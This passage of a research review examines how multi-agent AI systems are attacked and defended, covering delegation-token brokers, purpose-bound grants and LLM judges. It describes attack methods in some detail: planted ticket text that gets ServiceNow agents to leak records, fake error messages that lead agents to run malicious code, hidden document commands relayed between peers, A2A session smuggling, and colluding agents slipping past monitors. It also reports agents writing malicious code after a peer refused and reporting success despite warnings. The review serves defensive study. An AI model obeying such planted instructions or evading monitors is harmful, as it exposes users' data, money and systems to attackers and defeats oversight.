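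MCP's partial protection also depends on developers implementing the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### The broker and the attacks on it

Dantuluri and Sundi argue that the necessary parts exist but no standard combines them for agents that delegate to other agents. They combined the parts in an authorization broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools.

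In Maria's company, each agent would first prove its workload identity to the broker, and the first token would come from Maria's sign-in. When the orchestrator delegates the payment, it asks the broker for a new token. The broker issues one that has narrower permissions than the orchestrator's, expires soon and works only for the payment agent. The payment agent then sends its tool calls through the broker, which checks that the token has a valid signature and has not been revoked, that the right workload is using it and that its restrictions allow the action. The broker logs the delegation chain, and revoking a token also invalidates the tokens derived from it.

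The broker signs its tokens much as macaroons are signed, but agents cannot narrow the tokens on their own. The broker has to be available at every hand-off, and an attacker who obtained its signing secret could forge any token. In return, the broker can bind each token to its recipient and keep a complete record.

For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a default runtime, in which every agent shares one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed. All four threats succeeded against this runtime, and the broker blocked all four. The default runtime's failure was predictable because it had none of the eight protections.

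The more informative tests attacked the broker's own design. In eleven direct attacks, Dantuluri and Sundi:

- forged tokens from scratch and with a guessed secret
- removed a restriction, loosened one and submitted a malformed one
- replayed a stolen token and tried to bind it to a different workload
- requested a wider scope during an exchange and delegated a token that belonged to another agent
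- used an expired token and a token derived from a revoked one.

The broker resisted all eleven attacks. In a further test, it rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. The large number adds little evidence of security, because guessing an HMAC signature is practically impossible however often one tries. The test could have exposed a careless error in the broker's code, but it found none.

Dantuluri and Sundi then measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could perform. They generated 2,000 delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. With a shared credential, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its sub-task, 1.5 on average.

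The ratio between those figures depends on the size of the invented environment and on the assumption that the shared credential opens everything in it. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge the effect of size and put more weight on a different result. Under the broker, a sub-agent's access depends on its task and stays the same as the company adds systems, whereas a shared credential opens each new system too. This follows from the design and would hold in a real company if someone defined the sub-task as narrowly as in the experiment.

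Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a narrower token took about 5.4 microseconds. A broker that agents reach over a network would be slower, but the delay would probably be small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

One further attack succeeded. The broker accepts a stolen token if the attacker can also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi reasonably report this as an assumption of their design and not a flaw, but it makes the protection against theft no stronger than the system that issues workload identities. An attacker who has broken into the machine where the payment agent runs may well be able to use both the agent's token and its identity.

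The results also call for caution because both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that they say applies the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. They also did not connect the broker to a live model. This does not matter much for the attacks, which assume that the attacker controls the model's output, but it leaves open how often the broker would stop an honest agent from finishing its work. Developers will be tempted to widen an agent's permissions if the broker keeps refusing its requests.

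### A harmful payment within the permitted scope

The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies is only partly true. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as one that has permission for what it does but uses that permission in a way nobody intended. Because the broker checks permissions, it can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker's goal requires an action the agent's token doesn't permit.

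If the payment agent's token allows it to create payments in general, the broker will approve the altered payment. The sub-agent in the experiment had only 1.5 actions left on average, but one harmful action is enough to do damage. The experiment's actions were pairs of a tool and a resource. A real broker would have to represent payees and amounts in its rules before it could restrict them.

As with transaction tokens, narrowing permissions does not help if it comes too late. An orchestrator that has already accepted the false account number may ask the broker for a token that allows a single payment to that account. If the orchestrator's own authority covers payments to any account, the request is a valid attenuation, and the broker will issue the token and record an unbroken chain back to Maria.

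Attenuation guarantees that each agent gets no more authority than the agent that delegated to it, but it doesn't guarantee that each agent gets the right authority. Someone who knows what Maria approved and has not relied on the tampered invoice has to set the limits.

### Grants tied to a purpose

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, try to build more of the user's intention into the permission. When a user starts a task, a trusted program called an adapter turns it into a grant with these main parts:

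- the holder, which is the agent that may use the grant
- the purpose, such as summarising a contract
- the labels of the data that the agent may move
- the operations that it may perform
- the sinks, which are the places where data may go
- the number of further delegations allowed.

When an agent delegates, the purpose of the new grant must fall within that of the old one, and its labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the old grant's. The number of remaining delegations must also go down. A monitor outside the model checks every proposed action against the grant and refuses the action if any part does not match or if anyone has revoked a grant further up the chain.

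In one example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator has a worker agent format it. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The worker's grant lists the user as the only permitted destination, so the monitor blocks the transmission but still lets the summary through.

The basic test combined five office workflows, three routes for injecting instructions and three kinds of violation to make 45 attacks. The monitor blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues rightly call this a check that the program follows its specification, since each attack involved an action the grant plainly excluded.

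They also tested two small open models live, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. The monitor stopped every one of these proposals. Current frontier models might comply less often, but the monitor's decisions do not depend on how often a model complies. In longer runs, where Qwen's agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the monitor and in 9 with it. All 45 legitimate tasks finished. This is better evidence of usefulness than the broker experiment provides, though the tasks were still artificial.

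All nine leaks happened in code review. The agent's job there was to post a comment in a public repository, so the grant had to allow public comments. The compromised agent put details of an undisclosed security flaw into one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such a leak. A monitor that ignores message content has to treat a harmless comment and one that reveals a secret the same way when the agent, purpose, labels and destination are the same. Since it must allow the harmless comment, it also allows the one that reveals the secret.

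A filter that looks for the secret in outgoing messages closes this gap. In a separate test with 26 attacks, such a filter prevented every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because the user was supposed to receive some of the confidential material. DelegateGuard let three attacks through and blocked no legitimate action. A simple list of permitted destinations let the same three through, so the more elaborate grants did no better on this measure. In ten other cases, an agent acted after its task had ended or sent the wrong data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten, and the simple list stopped none.

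The purpose check is weaker than it sounds, because a purpose in the prototype is just a short text label. The monitor checks only that the label on an action falls under the label on the grant, not what the action is really for. Most of the protection against leaks came from the list of destinations.

The protection depends on that list being correct. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the original grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary operation, blocked legitimate work but let no attack through. The prototype's adapter fills in templates and does not infer what a user wants from ordinary language.

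A monitor can also control only the actions that pass through it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore want companies to combine it with network rules that stop agents from opening their own internet connections.

### Permission as a path back to a person

Tokens are not the only way to limit a chain of agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from Huawei, keep the permissions in a central graph. Its nodes are people, agents, documents and other resources, and its edges record relationships, such as the fact that Alice may view a folder or that she has delegated to a planning agent. When an agent asks for a document, the system checks two conditions:

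1. A chain of valid delegations leads from the agent back to a person who may view the document.
2. The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs.

Both must hold at the moment of the request. If Alice's delegation expires, the next check fails for every agent that depended on it, even those still holding an unexpired token. A company can also add agents to its existing rules without rewriting them. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated conditions, adding agents leaves people's permissions unchanged and that an agent gets access only if there is an authorized person, an unbroken delegation chain and a suitable session.

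The proof does not show that authority shrinks along the chain. The model supports limited delegations, but what counts as a narrower scope differs between a bank and a code repository, and Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment to future work.

They tested speed but ran no attacks. On artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest cases, a minority of much slower checks raised the average time to roughly double that of the same system without agents. These delays are far longer than the broker's few microseconds, but they come from a working authorization engine with a large store of permissions and are probably closer to what a company should expect.

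Ibrahim and Li illustrate the security benefit with a team of coding agents. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The agent that reads the document has permission only to read, so it cannot comply. A separate coding agent can push code only if the planning agent delegates that permission to it.

This helps as long as the planning agent is not fooled. If the reading agent reports that the design requires an immediate push, the planning agent may delegate the push to the coding agent, which will then have a valid chain back to Alice. Maria's orchestrator made the same mistake with the account number.

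Preventing that mistake requires a record of where a value came from as well as who is using it. Dantuluri and Sundi point to two systems that attempt this. CaMeL works out a plan from the user's own request and tracks data as the agent carries it out. PAuth lets a service verify that a value in a request came legitimately from the user's task and not from an injection. With such a check, the bank could refuse an account number that came from the text of an invoice. Someone would still have to decide which values an agent may take from a supplier's document. An invoice number is fairly harmless, but a new bank account needs confirmation from another source.

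## Agents that obey each other: the ServiceNow case and the peer-trust experiments

Maria's orchestrator passes on the attacker's account number because it trusts the reading agent's report. Her system at least has a fixed set of agents with fixed jobs, but in some commercial products, an agent that cannot finish a task can look for another agent to help, and planted text can influence what it asks for.

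### A support ticket that recruits an agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that read, sort and edit these records. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that text in a ticket could lead one of these agents to enlist another and leak confidential data.

AppOmni's Aaron Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorises support tickets and one that reads, creates and updates records. He then created an account for an ordinary user who could open new tickets but could not read anyone else's. From that account, he filed a ticket. In its description, he told any agent reading the ticket to first copy in the description of another ticket that the ordinary user was not allowed to see. He added that the agent could ask other agents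 for help if it couldn't do this alone.

When the administrator used the categorising agent on the new ticket, the agent treated the planted text as part of its task. ServiceNow's orchestrator then found an agent that could edit records. The confidential text ended up in the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to email out the contents of records.

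By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's privileges but different tools. The person who wrote the ticket had low privileges, but the system did not take those privileges into account. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is therefore not quite right to describe the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

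Controls that trace authority back to a person therefore handle this case poorly. A delegation token would have correctly named the administrator and the agents, but not the author of the ticket. Attenuation would have worked better, because a grant that covered only the new ticket would have kept the agents away from the confidential one.

### The default settings and ServiceNow's answer

The agents could find each other because of three conditions, all of which held by default:

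- **The language model supported discovery.** So did both of the models that customers could choose.
- **The agents were on the same team.** ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a customer deploys to the same channel, such as its Virtual Agent chat.
- **The agents were discoverable.** ServiceNow gives agents this status when a customer publishes them.

The attack also needed tools that ran autonomously, without asking the user to confirm each action.

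According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to say so more clearly. AppOmni does not report the team's reasons, but they may include that discovery lets agents complete tasks none of them could complete alone, that no agent exceeded the administrator's permissions, and that customers can change the settings involved. Costello agreed that there was no bug, and told The Hacker News (2025) that this was what alarmed him.

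ServiceNow's position is defensible as a description of the software, but its choice of defaults is harder to defend. Costello says customers often don't realise their agents share a team, and if so, ServiceNow has decided for them which agents may cooperate.

AppOmni recommends that customers:

- run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that the user reviews each action first
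- leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is (it is off by default)
- split agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that a particular task needs
- monitor what agents do and what they send each other, and look for departures from the original task.

The last recommendation is also a sales pitch, since AppOmni (2025) launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents that same month. The others only require customers to change or check their settings, with some loss of convenience.

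### False error messages

Costello showed that such an attack is possible, but not how often it works. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured the success rate of a similar attack on three agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT.

In the basic attack, a user asks the system to open a file. The agent that reads files finds a fake error message stating that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, which asks another agent to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

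Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents work on, from metadata, such as error reports and progress updates, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. The attacker's text starts as data and reaches the orchestrator as metadata. This is hard to defend against because a useful orchestrator has to respond to errors.

The researchers used four models from 2024 and ran each variant of the attack ten times. In the main test, which started from a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Three prompt injections from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of runs. These averages should be treated with some caution, because the paper's rates for individual models would give higher averages for AutoGen.

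When a user asked GPT-4o directly for the malicious action, it refused 72% of the time and never carried the action out. But when the same model powered the agents in the web test, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs.

A single agent's refusal did not reliably protect the system either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

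The attack by Triedman and colleagues is less distinct from prompt injection than they suggest, because a false error message in a file is still planted text that an agent wrongly follows. They also wrote their message to suit the task, whereas the older injections were general templates, so some of the gap may come from the wording. But the experiment shows that models that ignore a crude injection may accept one that looks like a routine status report. The researchers did not test any defences.

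### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested the role of the sender more directly. They tried to make 18 models install malicious software in three setups. In the first, a user gave the agent the command. In the second, the agent found the command in hidden text in a document. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer's terminal.

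The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, tried each up to three times per setup, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The right-hand column below, counted from the paper's detailed results, shows how often a given version worked on a given model.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Share of prompt versions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
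| Planted document | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

(*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) quotes lower figures for this study, including 82.4% for peer agents, which differ from those in the current version of the paper.)

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy, since even models that resisted the user or the document gave in to a peer. Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion. Twelve of the 18 models carried out no more versions of the prompt for a peer agent than for a user. The effect was large for a few of the more cautious models. Claude 4 Opus carried out two of the six versions for a user and five for a peer, and one Llama model went from none to four.

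The comparison also changed more than the sender. The user's prompt surrounded the command with odd spelling, urgent demands and orders not to ask for confirmation, but the first agent passed only the bare command to its peer. The peer's standing instructions also explained that other agents would call on it for specific operations. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to test the bare command from a user too.

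Under either explanation, an agent that summarises or forwards a request may remove the signs that would have made the next agent suspicious. Maria's payment agent has this problem because it never sees the white text on the invoice.

In a further test with three of the models, the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. Attacks by a user or a document still succeeded by adding a second command to the computer's address. The peer attack failed because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. The peer attack worked again when the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other programs. A tool's name or main purpose is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do with it.

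### What newer models do

The models in both experiments are now old. Research from 2026 uses different tests, so it doesn't directly show whether the same attacks would still work, but it is relevant to the explanation.

Some evidence suggests that models do not simply defer to other AI systems. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone, then rewrote each request so that the sender claimed to be an AI agent. The models refused the AI agent more often in every category, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power. These were chat requests without tools, so they don't show how an agent would treat a command from its own orchestrator. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation. When planted requests invoked authority, its agents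 acted on them at similar rates whoever the sender was. The loss of context at a hand-off may therefore matter more than any special trust in other AIs.

Teams of agents can still be less secure than single agents. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, gave one agent and a team the same tasks, models, tools and browser. For each of their three attacks, the team was much more vulnerable under at least one combination of model and conditions. In one attack, a malicious website gets the agents to reveal their roles and then leads them to hand a task back and forth without finishing it. This attack succeeded 80% of the time on average against teams using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected 92% of the attempts. A single agent was immune only because it had no other agent to delegate to.

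Malla and Siby also tried adding security instructions to the agents' prompts. For one model, this cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, but it helped the other models only modestly. Letting the models reason before they acted did not make them less susceptible.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) provides the most recent evidence, covering two popular coding products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In both, a strong model, the orchestrator, delegated reading to a smaller one. Codex's smaller model, working alone, adopted 58 of 180 test facts that it should have rejected. Its orchestrator adopted none when working alone, but the whole system adopted 44. Claude Code's error rate was within about one percentage point of its smaller model's and more than ten points above its orchestrator's. The experimenters forced the orchestrators to delegate, so the results do not show how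 often this happens in normal use.

This matters because companies often use cheaper models for routine reading, and those agents are the most exposed to text from strangers. A strong orchestrator offers little protection if it sees only a weaker agent's summary. Even without peer messages, models can differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions. In tests reported in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% of cases and against GPT-5.2 in 66.2%.

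The best recent models resist planted text much better than a blanket claim of 100% vulnerability would suggest, but a team of agents is not necessarily as resistant as its best member. Attacks between agents are also not always the most effective. In a six-agent test system in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injections through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, while another category of attack succeeded 43% of the time.

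### An authenticated agent that smuggles in instructions

None of the agents in the ServiceNow case was malicious, but an agent run by another company might be. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack by such an agent over the A2A protocol and called it agent session smuggling. Okta's stock-trade example came from this research.

A user talks to a financial assistant, which delegates questions about market news to a remote research assistant. A2A lets the two agents exchange several messages within one task and keep the conversation history. This helps when the remote agent needs to clarify a request, but it also lets a malicious agent adapt its approach from one message to the next.

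In Unit 42's first demonstration, the research assistant asked seemingly harmless follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second demonstration, the research assistant slipped in extra instructions while preparing its answer, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

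Unit 42 stresses that the protocol itself has no vulnerability and says it has not seen the attack in real use. It ran two demonstrations and gives no success rates, and its parent company sells products that address the problem. The demonstrations still show that a secure connection to the right agent doesn't make that agent's requests safe to follow.

A2A agents describe themselves in Agent Cards, and signing those cards gives limited help here. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the client knows the supplier's key, an impostor cannot pass off its own card as the supplier's. Unit 42 adds that signed credentials help create a reliable record of who took part.

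A signature leaves several other questions open:

- **Whether the description is true.** An agent's owner can sign a card that exaggerates its abilities or leaves out what it does with the data it receives.
- **Whether the agent is still safe.** An attacker may take over a genuine agent, or its owner may change how it works. The card can stay the same, or the owner can sign a new one.
- **Whether the card is safe to read.** Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack in which the card's text contains instructions. If the client puts the card straight into its model's input, the model may follow them and send a user's data to the attacker.
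- **Whether a particular message is legitimate.** The signature covers the card, not the requests that the agent makes later.

Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. That is probably true of the risk from malicious agents, but the ServiceNow case shows that such a system is still vulnerable if outsiders or junior staff can write text that its agents read.

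### Limiting what a peer's message can do

The obvious remedy is to treat messages from other agents as untrusted data, as AWS recommends. A harness would label the source of each part of a message and would not let another agent's text grant permission. Maria's payment agent would then check the company's own records for finance's approval and ignore the reading agent's note about it.

Agents still need to use much of what their peers send. *ATrust* (2026) points out that some defences discard a tool's whole reply when they detect an injection, including information that the task requires. ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request, then admits the parts of each reply that are relevant to it. This should keep out unrelated instructions, but it would probably help less with Maria's invoice, where the false account number is the sort of information the task requires. Unit 42's suggestion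 of checking each remote instruction against the user's original request has a similar weakness.

Restricting discovery reduces the damage when an agent is fooled. If ServiceNow's categorising agent had been unable to reach an agent that edits records, the planted instruction would have had much less effect. Companies can generalise AppOmni's advice about teams into a rule that agents may contact only the agents their task needs, and that someone must add each connection deliberately. Costello acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse any agent left on the team. The rule also gives little protection to a system like Maria's, where the orchestrator has to contact the payment agent to do its job.

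Requests that cross a privilege boundary therefore need approval as well. A request crosses one when text from someone with few permissions leads to an action that uses another person's greater permissions. Asking for approval only at these points would also spare users many of the routine prompts they learn to approve by reflex. Unit 42 wants the harness to pause the action and ask through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the application.

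Approval protects only the actions it covers. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested agents that load sets of instructions, called skills, that an attacker had tampered with. Approval systems were available for 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities it found, but gaps in what the systems checked or enforced left 31 of those 89 exploitable.

The person approving also needs to know where the request came from. If ServiceNow's administrator is asked only whether to update a ticket, the update will look routine. The approval prompt should show that another user's text led to the request, and that the update would copy a confidential record into that user's ticket. For Maria's payment, it should show the new account beside the one on the supplier's record, using values the payment system looked up itself.

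## Checking what one agent passes to the next: experiments with reviewing agents

Nobody at Maria's company has time to approve every message its agents send each other. Developers can give this work to a judge. Most of the judges that researchers have tested are language models. These judges can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they also miss some attacks and block some legitimate work.

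### Where a judge can sit

A judge can review a message between two agents, an agent's proposed action, the final output or the whole sequence of steps. Each would give the judge different information about Maria's tampered invoice.

| What the judge reviews | What it could notice | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | The reading agent's claim that finance has approved a new bank account | A false account number that comes without any suspicious claim |
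| Proposed action | A payment to an account that differs from the supplier's record, if the judge can see that record | How the new number got into the request |
| Final output | A report that does not match the payment | The fraud, until the money has gone |
| Whole sequence | An account number that travelled from a stranger's document into a payment | Steps in systems that the judge cannot see |

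*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), an evaluation of multi-agent systems, distinguishes checking where a message goes from checking how the recipient uses it. A routing check can prevent an unauthorised hand-off, while a check at the point of use can contain a false claim after it arrives but before any agent acts on it. Maria needs the check at the point of use, because all the hand-offs between her agents are authorised and the only fault is that one value is used wrongly.

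*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* points out that monitoring can also fail when one agent checks a condition and another acts on it later. For example, an agent might confirm a supplier's account on Monday, someone might then change the record, and the payment agent might pay on Thursday. A judge that sees only a note that the account was confirmed would have no reason to object.

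### What the judge has to see

A judge that sees only an amount and an account number can check little more than whether the request is well-formed. It also needs the original task, the sender, the authority behind the request and the source of the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that every hand-off include a readable summary of the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. The summary is meant for human overseers, but a model needs the same information. OpenAI says reviewers of an important action should see its proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination, because they can learn very little from the name of a familiar service.

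For Maria's payment, the judge might see something like this:

- **Original task:** pay the invoice that Maria's manager approved
- **Sender:** the orchestrator, using text from the reading agent
- **Authority:** Maria's, for this one payment
- **Source of the account number:** the invoice (it does not match the supplier's record)
- **Effect:** a transfer that the company may be unable to reverse

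The line about the source is the most useful, but ordinary software has to fill it in rather than the orchestrator, as with a prompt for human approval.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a design for engineering work that relies less on what agents write. Its hand-off records refer to stored objects that nobody can alter, and a message cannot change the facts on record. The receiving agent looks up the objects, obtains its own authority for the task and rechecks the evidence when it acts. It can reuse an earlier decision only if the objects, conditions, scope and versions still match.

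In Maria's company, the orchestrator would pass on a reference to the supplier's record instead of an account number, so the attacker's number would never reach the payment agent. This removes much of the need for a judge, but only where the company already has the correct information, so it would not help with a new supplier.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests a way to test the review process. A company would occasionally pick some completed tasks and ask reviewers to work out what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have intervened. If reviewers can't do this afterwards with plenty of time, a judge with the same records is unlikely to manage it during the task.

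### Teams with one faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how one unreliable agent affects a team. They used six existing multi-agent systems, which wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and compared chatbot answers. In some runs, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. In others, they inserted errors directly into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents did not know about the fault.

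The damage depended on how the team was organised:

- In linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, performance fell by 23.7%.
- In flat teams, where agents talk to each other as equals, it fell by 10.5%.
- In hierarchical teams, where some agents discuss the work under a higher-level agent, it fell by 5.5%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of the same answer and can compare them. The orchestrator at the top of Maria's system receives only one reading of the invoice, so it has nothing to compare, and a hierarchy without that comparison may be no safer than a chain.

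The ranking was the same for both models tested and both ways of adding errors, but the exact figures are less reliable. Only two systems represented each structure, and one linear and one flat system did only coding, the task the errors harmed most. The paper's conclusion also gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%.

The researchers then tried two repairs on one linear and one flat system. The "Challenger" is an addition to every agent's instructions that encourages it to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message, looks for errors and corrects them. The linear system, Self-collaboration, solved these percentages of a set of programming problems:

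| | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Agent with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The abstract reports that the repairs recovered "up to 96.4% errors". That figure is the best result, in which the system with both repairs regained 31.7 of the 32.9 percentage points it had lost to faulty instructions. When errors were inserted into messages instead, it regained about 93% of the loss.

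These are large improvements, and the Challenger achieved most of them without an extra agent. But the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, and nobody designed the errors to get past the Inspector. An agent that can rewrite every message also has a lot of power over the team if it goes wrong.

In the experiments, faults in agents that assign work did more damage than faults in agents that carry it out, so a company that can review only some messages might start with the orchestrator's instructions. Code that ran but did the wrong thing also did more damage than code with broken syntax. A judge that checks only the format of a message would miss the more harmful kind of error.

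### What central review costs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They ran 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, giving each structure the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator checked the sub-agents' work before combining it.

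Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination, based on the text that agents produce along the way. They do not show that a central reviewer prevents three quarters of the mistakes in the finished work. When the researchers counted failed tasks, they found only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as with a single agent.

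On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. Central review therefore seems to have made up for what was lost by splitting the work, but centralised teams did no better than a single agent. They also took an average of 27.7 turns per task, 285% more than the 7.2 a single agent took. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the growth of errors had no statistically significant relationship with success.

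Even this comparison does not isolate the reviewer's effect, because the orchestrator in a centralised team also divides up the work and runs several rounds. The results also varied by task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research news, company filings and operations at the same time, but 50.3% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

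The orchestrators were better at catching some errors than others. Failures to take earlier information into account fell to 8.3%, from 15.8–25.2% with single agents. Accumulated numerical errors fell only to 18.3%, from 20.9–24.1%. A company shouldn't need a language model to check numbers, since ordinary software can compare an invoice total with a purchase order exactly.

### Judges under attack

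These experiments tested reviewing agents on mistakes, whereas an attacker tries to make a harmful request look legitimate. Meta's AlignmentCheck, a language-model judge designed for such attacks, compares everything an agent has done so far with what the user asked for. If a travel-planning agent starts to summarise the user's private conversations, for example, AlignmentCheck should notice the change of goal and stop the agent. It is part of a set of open-source security tools that *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes as a "final layer of defense".

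On Meta's own benchmark of 600 scenarios, half of them malicious, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless runs. Chennabasappa and colleagues also applied it to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. AlignmentCheck thus stopped almost one in ten of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Adding a small, fast classifier for known attack phrases reduced the share of successful attacks further, to 1.75%.

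The recorded runs came from single agents and contained only one type of attack. Because the runs were recorded, the agents could not react to being stopped. Maria's invoice would also be a harder case for AlignmentCheck. She asked for a payment to the supplier, and the payment agent appears to be making one, so there is no obvious change of goal.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested judges inside teams of agents. In the main experiment, several coding agents fixed different problems in a shared project while a compromised agent tried to introduce a security flaw. The agents used GPT-5.4, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano monitored each action. In another version, two agents colluded. The researchers compared the monitor with three other defences: security instructions in the agents' prompts, a "guardian" that also remembers earlier actions, and a separate model that summarises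 tool results before the working agent sees them.

| Defence | Successful attacks by one compromised agent | Successful attacks by colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with memory | 12% | 34% |
| Summarising model | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian prevented most attacks by a single compromised agent, but no defence had a measurable effect on collusion. The differences in the right-hand column are well within the margin of error. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own.

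The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. This did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because the agents tried again and found an acceptable way to continue. Blocking a single action is therefore much less disruptive than ending a whole task. Making the monitor less sensitive eliminated the false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

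Summarising reduced the share of coding problems solved by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not there was an attack, because it lost useful details. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar measure, paraphrasing messages as they pass between agents. Paraphrasing may remove a hidden instruction, but, like summarising, it may also remove the signs of an attack.

A judge can be deceived, like any other model that reads untrusted text. Hagag and colleagues used attacks that did not adapt to the defences, which they acknowledge probably makes the defences look better than they are. They also found that the choice of model mattered more than any other factor they measured. In one browser test, single agents without any added defence carried out 0% to 27% of harmful requests, depending on the model.

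### False alarms and shared mistakes

Small error rates add up when a task involves many hand-offs. Suppose a judge stops 2% of sound hand-offs and its errors are independent. A task with *n* sound hand-offs then gets through without interruption with probability 0.98ⁿ. The judge interrupts 9.6% of sound tasks with 5 hand-offs and 33.2% of those with 20. To keep the figure below 5% for 20 hand-offs, the judge could stop only about one sound hand-off in 390.

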